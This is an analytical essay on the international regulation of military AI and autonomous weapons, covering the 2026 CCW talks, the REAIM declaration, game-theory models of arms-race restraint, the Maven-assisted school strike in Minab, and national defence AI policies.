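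The Netherlands, as chair, presented a draft and revised it after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later 76 countries had taken that position, 70 of them CCW members, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that all 128 members had reached consensus in the expert group, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

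The counts of support for a treaty measure different things. Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for Stop Killer Robots, lists 130 countries that have at some point supported a binding instrument. The 76 were ready to negotiate on the basis of one particular draft. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the total midway through the November conference, close to the 100 that Reuters reported. The 76 matter most for what happens next, because supporting a treaty in general is easier than accepting a specific text.

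The CCW's Review Conference opened on 16 November. Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Some formal meetings were later cancelled because of Russia's objections to the rules of procedure, and delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words.

They finished after four in the morning on 21 November. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but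 "could have been much worse".

The diplomat's description seems about right. The members now have a possible accord to work on and a date, whereas before they had only "elements". But they could still end up with a voluntary text in 2028. Campaigners would then have waited two years for something similar to what REAIM already offers, though possibly with American and Russian support.

The delay matters because governments find it easier to give up a weapon before their armies depend on it. Activists told the Associated Press that armed forces had already used drones that can strike targets on their own, but only in a few cases. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

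### Ways around a veto

Any CCW member can propose a new protocol under Article 8 of the convention. The Secretary-General then asks all the members for their views, and if at least 65 agree, he must convene a negotiating conference that every country may attend. Stop Killer Robots recommended this route if consensus failed. The 70 members that accept the experts' draft would be enough if almost all of them were also willing to overrule Russia and the United States, but many may not be. In September, Brazil read out a joint statement in which 47 countries stressed that they wanted a consensus outcome.

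The campaign's paper does not mention that Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore open the conference, but Russia could attend and claim a veto over the result.

The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote, so a few states cannot block it. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within days. China joined the treaty in 2020, the United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia did not join.

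Just Security predicted before the A Coruña summit that calls for a treaty through the Assembly would be loud if the CCW did not agree to full negotiations, which is what happened. It also thought states would then be unlikely to agree to a second formal process on military AI as a whole. REAIM might have to become a lower priority, or the two subjects might merge. A treaty process could therefore displace the broader work on military AI, while campaigners fear the reverse, that voluntary texts will displace a treaty.

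### Would a treaty without the great powers help?

Critics of this approach can point to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It had 74 members in October 2025, according to the United Nations, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Members can also leave a treaty, as Poland, Finland and the Baltic states moved to do with the mine ban when they felt threatened. If the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind some of the countries most likely to use them.

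The same three countries have not endorsed "Pathways to Action" either, which weakens this argument for REAIM. The declaration's advantage is that its endorsers include countries that use or build such weapons and might refuse a treaty. Ukraine is the most important example. It abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and needs drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts their radio link. Ukraine seems very unlikely to give these up during the war, but it has already endorsed recommendations to test them and keep records.

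A treaty can also affect countries outside it. If South Korea or Germany joined, for example, their companies might have to stop exporting banned weapons. Stop Killer Robots argues that states that value international law should go ahead even if others refuse, to protect the principle. This seems reasonable as long as these states do not expect quick results from Russia or the United States.

The great powers have sometimes accepted a ban on a weapon before any army had used it widely. In 1995 the CCW's members banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and the United States, China and Russia all joined the ban. Campaigners cite this as proof that the CCW can work. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, while Ukraine and Russia already use AI-guided drones.

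The proposed treaty's most serious limitation is its scope. Stop Killer Robots argued that a treaty was urgent partly by citing reports of harm to civilians from military AI in Gaza and Iran. Much of that evidence concerns software that suggests targets to officers, which the treaty would mostly leave alone but the declaration covers, however mildly. A government worried about officers who approve a machine's suggestions in a few seconds would find more relevant advice in "Pathways to Action" than in a treaty on autonomous weapons, so it has good reason to want both.

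### What would show who is right

The CCW's deadline is one test of whether consensus can work. If the members agree by 2028 on binding prohibitions that Russia and the United States accept, the countries that insisted on consensus will have been right to wait. If they extend the talks again, or adopt a text without prohibitions, it will be much harder to argue against moving to the General Assembly.

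If a majority does write a treaty there, its effect will depend on which countries join. Fifty members without advanced drones would change little on the battlefield. It would matter much more if Ukraine, Türkiye, South Korea or France joined, particularly if one of them then cancelled a weapon or removed a weapon's function for attacking people. Supporters of REAIM should face the same test. They would need to show that an endorser had delayed, changed or rejected a system because of a recommendation in the declaration, not because the country's own rules already required it.

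The claim that voluntary texts displace treaties is the easiest to check, because governments state their positions in public. If endorsers of "Pathways to Action" start citing REAIM as a reason not to negotiate, the campaigners will have been right to be suspicious. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama have so far done the opposite.

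## Does restraint cost military advantage?

Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters in A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". As Waldersee summarised the remark, they want responsible restrictions on military AI but do not want to limit themselves in comparison with adversaries. The phrase does not appear in his summit speech, where he argued more mildly that regulation "must be practical".

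Brekelmans also told Reuters that Russia and China were "moving very fast", and that this made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use. "The two go hand-in-hand," he said. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark about a prisoner's dilemma, in which the side that restrains itself loses out and a faster rival is a reason for less restraint. If development and responsible use do go together, then responsible use must bring some military benefit, and the dilemma is at least partly an illusion.

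Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily writer who defended China's refusal to endorse the declaration, also called the fear that rivals would break the rules "a classic prisoner's dilemma", according to Geopolitechs.

### One round of the game

Suppose two rival states each choose between restraint and racing. Restraint might mean that an operator has to approve every drone strike, and racing might mean dropping that rule in order to strike faster. Each government values the possible outcomes as follows:

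- T = 4 if it races alone and gains an edge
- R = 3 if both restrain themselves
- P = 2 if both race, which costs money and causes accidents but puts neither ahead
- S = 1 if it restrains itself alone and falls behind

| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| State A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

State A does not know what B will do, but racing is better for A either way. If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraint. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by both showing restraint. Promising restraint beforehand does not help, because each side would still gain by breaking its promise.

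*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI safety scenarios based on game theory, includes a very similar case. The defence minister of a mid-sized state is negotiating with a rival over autonomous weapons, and the minister's laboratories already fly prototype drones that can kill without human confirmation. The minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival keeps to a limit. The scenario is invented, so it illustrates the argument but is not evidence of how real ministers rank the outcomes.

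*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a more general version. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, after the rival's is multiplied by a number representing the intensity of the rivalry. Suppose that number is 1 and both states start with a capability of 10, so each has a security score of 0. If one slows down and reaches only 8, its score falls to −2 and its rival's rises to 2. If both slow down to 8, both scores are still 0, so neither loses ground to the other.

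The paper concludes that if safety work slows the growth of capability, competing states will cut it to the lowest level they can get away with. That condition is doubtful for much military software. For example, stopping a drone from mistaking tractors for tanks makes it both safer and better at destroying tanks.

### Repeating the game

Rival states usually deal with each other for decades, so a government has to consider how its rival will respond to cheating. Suppose each side restrains itself as long as the other does, but races forever once it discovers that the other has cheated. The decision whether to cheat then depends on the discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a benefit in the next round is worth now. If a round lasts a year and d is 0.7, a benefit next year is worth 70% of the same benefit this year.

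A government that keeps to the agreement gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A government that cheats gets 4 in the first round and 2 in every later one, or 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5.

With d at 0.7, for example, restraint is worth 10 and cheating about 8.7. If both governments care enough about the future, they can show restraint without being kind or trusting each other's motives.

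This calculation assumes that the victim notices the cheating after one round. If the cheating goes undetected for k rounds, the cheater receives 4 in each of those rounds and 2 in each round after, and the condition for restraint becomes d^k ≥ 0.5. For three rounds, d must be at least about 0.79. The government with a discount factor of 0.7 would now cheat, because three undetected rounds raise the value of cheating to about 11, while restraint is still worth 10.

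| Rounds before the rival responds (k) | Smallest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

These figures depend heavily on the payoffs, which are made up. In a single round only the order of the payoffs matters, but in a repeated game their size matters too. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 4, d would have to be at least 0.67 with immediate detection and 0.87 with a delay of three rounds. The model is therefore useful for showing what makes restraint harder, but not for predicting whether two particular countries will manage it.

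The discount factor also includes the chance that there will be no next round. A government that might lose a war this year has little reason to give up a weapon now for a stable relationship in ten years. By this reasoning, an agreement on military AI is easiest to keep in peacetime, when governments need the weapons least.

### Why software makes cheating easier

A satellite can photograph missile silos or bombers on a runway, but not a drone's software. Two drones of the same model may look identical even though one waits for an operator's approval before striking and the other does not, and an army can switch a drone between the two with a software update. Watching a drone attack may not reveal the difference either. During Operation Spiderweb, a Russian officer who saw a drone dive towards a bomber could not have told from the ground whether an operator had approved the strike.

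For rules about what software may do, k is therefore likely to be large. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that neither diplomacy nor technical verification is prepared for problems of this kind, and that AI researchers should work with arms control specialists on new tools. Until such tools exist, two rivals that promise to keep an operator in charge of every strike have little means of checking each other's compliance.

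A government could also make the opposite mistake. If a fault made a drone attack without approval, the neighbouring country might conclude that its rival had secretly changed the rules. Under a policy of permanent retaliation, that one accident would end the agreement for good. Racing for two rounds and then returning to restraint would make the agreement safer against accidents, but it needs more patient governments. With the payoffs above, it works only if d is at least 0.62. Retaliating for only one round would deter only a government that valued the future exactly as much as the present.

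The November agreement between Trump and Xi on human involvement would also be hard to check. Some other promises are much easier to monitor. If two countries agree to set up a crisis line, each can call it to check that it works. If one promises to publish its policy on autonomous weapons, the other can read the policy, although it still cannot be sure that officers follow it.

### When caution makes an army stronger

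The prisoner's dilemma assumes that a government does better by racing whatever its rival does. But suppose careful testing makes weapons so much more reliable that a government would rather both sides test than race ahead alone. Mutual testing (R) is then worth 4 and racing alone (T) is worth 3, while mutual racing (P) and testing alone (S) stay at 2 and 1. Each government now does best by matching its rival, testing carefully if the rival does and racing if the rival races.

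This game is called a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all work together, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, yet a hunter who suspects the others will leave goes after the hare. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, used the story in his 1978 article "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" to show that states may fail to cooperate even when none wants to exploit the others.

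With these payoffs, the choice depends on trust. Restraint is better if a government thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its rival will restrain itself too. If a ministry sees its rival's testing rules, sends officers to a joint exercise and becomes 60% confident instead of 40%, it should switch from racing to restraint. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same information would make no difference, because racing is the better choice even against a restrained rival.

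The voluntary exchanges in "Pathways to Action" are thus much more useful if military AI resembles a stag hunt than if it resembles a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* makes a similar distinction, classifying races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts.

But it isn't obvious why the decision to test should depend on the rival, since tests that improve an army's weapons do so whether or not the enemy tests its own. The main reason the decision might be a stag hunt is that testing takes time. An army that spends a year testing may end up stronger, but its rival could attack during that year with a large number of untested drones. If there is little danger of that, or if the untested drones would mostly fail, testing is better whatever the rival does, and S is greater than P. There is then no dilemma, and the government needs good advice and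 the money to follow it, but no treaty or trust.

The game changes again if a race between two states is a disaster for both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that a race could speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, so governments might delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI. A government might then prefer falling behind to a mutual race, so P is lower than S. This is the game of chicken, in which each side would rather give way than crash but hopes the other will give way first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. That reasoning applies well to systems that might endanger their owner, but much less to a drone that recognises tanks.

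### Which measures cost something

The recommendations that REAIM published in A Coruña involve different strategic incentives, so one answer for the whole declaration would be misleading. The table sorts the main recommendations by whether they help the armed force that adopts them even if its rivals do not.

| Measure | Does it serve the user anyway? | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Yes. Commanders learn when a system works | Time before first use |
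| Training | Yes. Operators notice more errors | Instructors and time |
| Data protection | Yes. The enemy finds it harder to deceive the software | Money and some convenience |
| Audit trails and incident reports | Mostly. Engineers can find and correct faults | Secrecy, if the records leak; embarrassment |
| Risk assessments and legal reviews | Mostly. They prevent some unlawful or useless purchases | Speed, especially after frequent updates |
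| Tying systems to tested uses | Mostly. Fewer failures in unfamiliar conditions | Freedom to improvise in an emergency |
| Human judgement on suggested targets | Often. People catch some of the software's mistakes | Speed |
| Sharing policies and allowing visits | Only if rivals respond well | Secrecy |
| Crisis communication | Only if the rival answers and believes the message | Very little |

Brekelmans was right that development and responsible use go together in testing, training and data protection, because an army that neglects these mostly harms itself. He was also right about the dilemma, but it applies mainly to measures that slow down attacks or reveal information, and the declaration calls for very little in either area.

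The declaration's mildness makes it less useful as a restraint, but also weakens the military argument against endorsing it. A government that follows the recommendations loses some time to testing and review, but it does not have to give up a weapon, open a secret laboratory to outsiders or wait for an operator when the radio link is dead. The United States and China gave several reasons for being wary of international rules, but they could not convincingly argue that following this declaration would greatly reduce their military power.

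Some restraints also hinder an army less if it does the required work before a war. A six-month legal review is a nuisance in peacetime but may be intolerable during a war. If lawyers have already approved a drone and agreed which kinds of update require a new review, they can deal with most changes quickly. Training can also be done in advance, so that officers already know before an attack that a program performs badly in fog, for example.

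### The pressure for autonomy in Ukraine

Ukraine offers the strongest argument that restraint can put an army at a disadvantage. Boswijk, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said that AI had cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to seconds. He thought soldiers had to learn to use it so that a larger enemy could not overpower them. When he visited a command post near Dnipro, the count of Russian soldiers killed by Ukrainian forces, shown on a screen, rose from 140 to 211 in two hours. Boswijk did not say how many of those attacks depended on AI, but at that pace a rule that added even a few minutes to each strike would have a noticeable effect.

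Jamming adds to the pressure, because a drone that needs approval in the final seconds is wasted if the enemy has cut its radio link. An imperfect autonomous drone may then be better than a supervised one that never reaches its target. The prisoner's dilemma looks realistic for a rule requiring this approval, because Russia would gain if Ukraine followed the rule and Russia did not, and neither side could easily check the other's software.

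But autonomous systems do not always perform better. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data in which the targeting software Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Bloomberg published these data in 2024, so the gap may have narrowed since. The accuracy figures also do not reflect that software can search far more images than a person can.

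If those figures still held, leaving out the analysts would make an army faster but worse at recognising its targets. With a clear radio link, a drone crew would probably hit more of the right targets by keeping a person involved. When the link fails, only the software can guide the drone. A sensible rule, which the declaration would permit, could therefore require human approval where communications allow it and strict testing where they do not.

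Boswijk's visit provides some evidence that careful measurement can itself give a military advantage. The Ukrainian unit recorded how every mission went, including which drone performed best and which software version had the highest success rate. If engineers know that the newest version misses more often than the old one, they can correct it or go back. These records fall short of the full testing that the declaration recommends, because they count successful attacks and may miss harm to civilians. Still, the army evidently considers good records worth the effort, even while fighting for survival.

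### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Other counts of the dead are as high as 175.

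American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, which Palantir supplies. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many teams worked at the same time and had prepared some of the targets long in advance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven lets officers plan a strike by clicking and dragging within one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

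*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the most detailed account of the error, a Bloomberg investigation of an internal Pentagon review. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as military. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base next door. A satellite picture from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

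Two later decisions made it less likely that anyone would catch the mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%. At Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, the team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the attack. The pace of the campaign also left officers much less time to check targets than in earlier wars. Some of them reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not in this case.

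Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first part of this defence is consistent with the reported findings. If the database listed a school as a military site, the program could work as intended and still recommend the school as a target. But the officers who expected a warning had misunderstood what the program would do. Training before use is supposed to prevent such misunderstandings, and a test with a few deliberately outdated entries would have exposed this one.

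Investigators reportedly found that reliance on Maven was one of several causes of the strike, so headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstate the finding. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders cannot tell how much each cause mattered. In March, sources told The Washington Post (2026) that an intelligence error had probably caused the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

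American forces had also made such mistakes with much less AI. Lawfare recalled a 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, and investigators blamed human error. The better argument against Maven's role in Minab is that it left less time to find an old mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but turned it into operational decisions very quickly, with fewer opportunities to verify it.

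If an analyst had spent half an hour comparing old and new pictures of each of the 1,000 targets, the work would have taken 500 hours, or ten hours for a team of 50. The delay would probably have been shorter, because the school had been visible for years and analysts could have checked it and other fixed sites before the war began. The trade-off between speed and care is real for a missile launcher that may drive away in ten minutes, but it was mostly avoidable in Minab.

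Software could also speed up some checks. Some targeting experts hope that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps will find anomalies for people to review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company's new focus on civilian protection. If such checks take seconds and work well, an army can be more careful without becoming much slower. Nobody has yet published evidence that these functions would have stopped the Minab strike.

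There is also reason to doubt that AI by itself will reduce civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026) examined American strikes in Somalia after the Pentagon introduced Maven there in December 2017. It found that civilian harm increased, and it found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. The number of strikes that used the software is secret, so these findings do not show that Maven caused the increase.

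Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely get features to prevent such harm because they rarely ask for them. This reflects their priorities more than military competition. A rival's speed might explain why an army would refuse a ten-minute delay, but not why it would refuse a warning that its target has a playground.

### What the speed achieved in Iran

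The gain from racing, T in the model, may also be smaller than it looks. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the 38 days to 8 April, including 1,500 air defence targets and more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, according to a White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The speed has some value, because destroying air defences quickly protects pilots. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI helped leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react".

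O'Connor wrote, citing Axios, that by July Cooper was telling Washington his forces had mostly run out of listed targets. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, thought leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war is a poor example for the argument that faster targeting decides wars and that militaries therefore cannot accept any restraint on it. It also does not prove that a slower campaign would have gone better.

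Governments could learn more about these payoffs than they do now. Lewis argued that an army that does not assess the effects of its operations cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse. An army could compare similar strikes with and without an extra check, counting the delays, missed targets and civilian deaths. Without such figures, ministers can only guess how much military advantage restraint sacrifices, if any.

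## Do voluntary declarations change what armed forces do?

Several groups of people have to act on a recommendation before it affects a military operation. If a government endorses the advice to use each AI system only in conditions where testers have validated it, officials have to write this into defence policy, buyers have to put it into contracts, and instructors have to teach it. Finally, an officer has to keep a drone on the ground when it is snowing if nobody has tested it in snow. Any of these steps can fail, and outsiders can usually see only the first.

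A declaration can also affect armed forces indirectly. Allies that have endorsed the same kind of testing may expect to see each other's results before a joint operation. A government that did not endorse the declaration may face awkward questions after an accident. Diplomats can also reuse the wording in a UN resolution or a treaty. These indirect effects matter most for the United States and China, which have made no promise under "Pathways to Action".

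### What endorsing governments did at home

The clearest evidence comes from Australia, which endorsed all three REAIM texts. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) states that the settings implement the country's commitments under the Call to Action, the Blueprint and the US-led Political Declaration. Every AI capability must have a named "Accountable Officer" at each stage of its life, so investigators would at least know whom to question after a failed strike. When a system passes from the team that buys it to the unit that uses it, the first officer must document its risks and limits and tell the next officer about them.

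Even here it is hard to say how much REAIM contributed. The department also drew on Australia's 2019 ethics framework for AI and a 2024 policy for the whole government, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already obliged Australia to review new weapons. The department's own policy leaves a lot of work for later, including ways to monitor whether staff comply, which its AI centre is responsible for developing.

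In other countries, the main rules often came before REAIM. The table shows each country's record of endorsement and the dates of its national rules, mostly from *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026).

| Country | REAIM texts endorsed | Military AI rules | Relation to REAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2023, 2024, 2026 | Principles, 2019 | Earlier |
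| United States | 2023, 2024 | Weapons directive, 2012; ethical principles, 2020 | Earlier |
| Britain | 2023, 2024, 2026 | Principles, 2022; directive, 2024 | Principles earlier; directive two months after Seoul |
| Japan | 2023, 2024, 2026 | Research and development guideline, 2025 | Later, but the reason is unclear |
| Australia | 2023, 2024, 2026 | Policy settings, 2025 | Later, and officials cite REAIM |
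| India | None | Evaluation framework, 2024 | Five weeks after India declined to endorse in Seoul |

The British directive shows why timing alone is weak evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) argues that responsible AI processes increase assurance between NATO allies, who need a common approach. That would have been a good reason to write the directive even if there had been no summit.

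Each major British defence organisation has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The ministry published these officers' first report in October 2025, four months before "Pathways to Action" recommended such a post. The US National Security Agency also had one before the recommendation, so REAIM seems to have copied national practice. Showing that the recommendation worked would require an example of a country that appointed its first such officer because of it, and no clear case has come to light.

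Officials from other countries gave REAIM more credit at the 2025 regional consultations. According to Afina, they reported that both earlier texts had informed national policies and that REAIM discussions had informed legal reviews of weapons. Participants also thought the 2024 regional consultations had helped prompt the many African AI strategies that appeared in 2024 and 2025.

These reports are useful but hard to check, because Afina did not name the countries that made them. Officials at meetings organised by REAIM's hosts also had some reason to be polite, and two of those hosts, Spain and South Korea, paid for the study. But the participants also criticised REAIM's invitations, procedures and Western leadership, so politeness probably does not explain all of their praise.

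A bigger problem with comparing endorsers with everyone else is that governments find it easier to endorse a declaration if they already have a policy on military AI. Suppose 40 of 100 countries have a policy, and 30 of those 40 endorse a declaration, along with 15 of the 60 without a policy. Two thirds of the endorsers would then have a policy, compared with 18% of the non-endorsers, even if the declaration had changed nothing.

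### Similar rules outside REAIM

India is the most useful comparison. On 17 October 2024, its chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, and the head of its defence research organisation launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in the armed forces, according to the government portal IndiaAI. *Defence ops to get smarter* (The Week, 2024) lists the framework's five principles as reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Guidelines published with the framework give developers and evaluators specific measures for meeting those principles. In a submission to the UN, the Government of India also called human judgement and oversight essential.

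India therefore wrote rules similar to REAIM's while refusing to endorse its texts. This shows that a government's refusal to endorse is a poor guide to what it does at home. Indian officials could still have borrowed ideas from REAIM, because they attended its Seoul summit.

Countries also clearly did not need to endorse a declaration to have a national AI strategy. Afina lists eight countries whose strategies officials mentioned at the consultations. Of the two texts with full public lists of endorsers, Azerbaijan had endorsed only the Call to Action, while Kenya, Ghana and the Philippines later endorsed "Pathways to Action". Egypt, India, Kazakhstan and Vietnam endorsed neither. The sample is small, and some of the strategies are mainly civilian.

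Governments had other reasons to write such documents. UNIDIR's *Draft guidelines for the development of a national strategy on AI* recalls that the UN Secretary-General, in his New Agenda for Peace, recommended that governments "urgently develop national strategies" on responsible AI. At that time, only a handful of national strategies had a section on security and defence. More governments have since started writing them, but the UN's advice, the war in Ukraine and the rapid progress of AI would all have encouraged this too.

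Military self-interest can produce some of the practices that declarations call for. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student study for UNIDIR, reports that by 2025 Russia was collecting large amounts of drone video and data on strike outcomes and individual operators' performance. Russia has not endorsed any REAIM text and keeps these records to improve its tactics. The records could also help investigators, if the Russian government allowed an investigation.

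### From policy to purchase

A policy has little effect on software if its buyers ignore the policy. Goussac and Boulanin found that it "remains difficult to establish" how states are carrying out their commitments on responsible AI as they speed up procurement. They recommend that states first refer explicitly to those commitments in their procurement rules, and also publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols.

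Britain has done more than most endorsers but still has gaps. Its 2024 procurement model sets maximum delivery times of five years for equipment and three for digital programmes, but does not explain how the country's promises on responsible AI fit in. In November 2025 the defence ministry began a trial of an "AI Model Arena", where it tests models for performance, reliability, robustness and security. This should help buyers check suppliers' claims, though the ministry may never make such testing a requirement.

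Contracts are another weak point. Under the 2024 directive, officials writing contracts should consider access to data, algorithms and the resulting models. But the ministry's standard intellectual property conditions were designed for patents, designs and technical documents, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. If a target-recognition program kept mistaking buses for troop carriers, the ministry might have no clear right to inspect the training data. CSIS also cites a 2025 parliamentary inquiry that found AI experts had limited influence on decisions about what to buy.

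Ukraine buys much faster. Brave1, a state-led programme, lets military units choose from more than 1,000 products in an online marketplace. Goussac and Boulanin write that products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but little is known about how reviewers conduct it. The number of products that reviewers have rejected or sent back would be some of the best evidence of whether responsible AI rules affect a wartime army. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose regulating AI in defence.

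According to HCSS, officials from France, Britain, Singapore, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia discussed shared problems in carrying out responsible AI principles at a closed meeting in A Coruña. All seven countries endorsed the declaration. If one of them adopts another's test or contract clause as a result, REAIM will have had an effect beyond the endorsements.

### Three older voluntary texts

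Other voluntary commitments have had longer to influence armed forces. They differ in how easily outsiders can see a breach and in whether anyone with money or legal power insists on compliance.

**Anti-satellite tests.** In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired from Earth at satellites. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own satellites and created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The pledge is narrow, since a country that makes it can still own such missiles or use them in a war. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling on states not to conduct such tests. By late 2023, 37 countries had made the pledge, including every EU member.

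Only the United States, China, India and Russia have ever destroyed a satellite in this way, and the last three did not join the pledge. No country is known to have carried out another such test in the three years after the American announcement, but this is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because these tests were already rare. There were four in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021, including the American one in 2008. If tests happened at random at that rate, there would be a 45% chance of seeing none in any three years. It would take about 11 years without a test to bring that chance below 5%.

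China last destroyed a satellite in 2007, so its restraint since the 2022 pledge does not show a change in conduct. Breaches of the pledge are easier to detect than breaches of rules for software, because radar can track the debris from a destroyed satellite.

**Private military companies.** The non-binding Montreux Document of 2008 restates the law that applies to private military and security companies and adds more than 70 good practices, such as checking a company's record before hiring it. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the work. Seventeen states supported it at first, including the United States, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, and more than 50 support it now.

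The Montreux Document on private military and security companies gained force through a 2010 industry code, in which companies accepted rules on the use of force, vetting and training. An association of governments, companies and civil society groups began overseeing the code in 2013. The US State Department later required companies bidding to guard its diplomats to be members, and a Swiss law in force since 2015 requires security companies working abroad from Switzerland to join the code.

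This is good evidence that a voluntary text can lead to enforceable rules, but weaker evidence that civilians became safer, because the number of armed contractors in Iraq also fell when American troops left. Russia did not join, and its Wagner Group expanded in Africa. In 2023 the UN human rights office reported that Malian soldiers and foreign military personnel widely identified as Wagner fighters had killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura the previous year.

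**Explosive weapons in towns.** In November 2022 more than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and France, endorsed a political declaration in Dublin on explosive weapons in populated areas. They agreed to adopt policies under which their forces would, as appropriate, limit or refrain from using these weapons when their use may be expected to harm civilians. They also agreed to train their forces and, where feasible, to collect data on the weapons' effects. As with REAIM, the wording leaves governments a lot of discretion.

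Russia, China and Israel did not endorse the declaration. Russia kept bombarding Ukrainian cities, and Israel bombed Gaza heavily from October 2023. Action on Armed Violence, a British charity that counts casualties in news reports, recorded steep rises in civilian casualties from explosive weapons in both 2023 and 2024. Non-endorsers caused much of this harm, so the totals are weak evidence of whether endorsers became more careful. The declaration does not appear to have put effective pressure on the countries that did not endorse it.

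The United States also shows how little an endorsement binds a later government. In August 2022, three months before the Dublin conference, the Pentagon adopted a detailed plan to reduce civilian harm, so the declaration cannot have caused it. The United States endorsed the declaration, but by the time of the Minab strike in 2026, a new administration had cut most of the staff who worked on reducing civilian harm.

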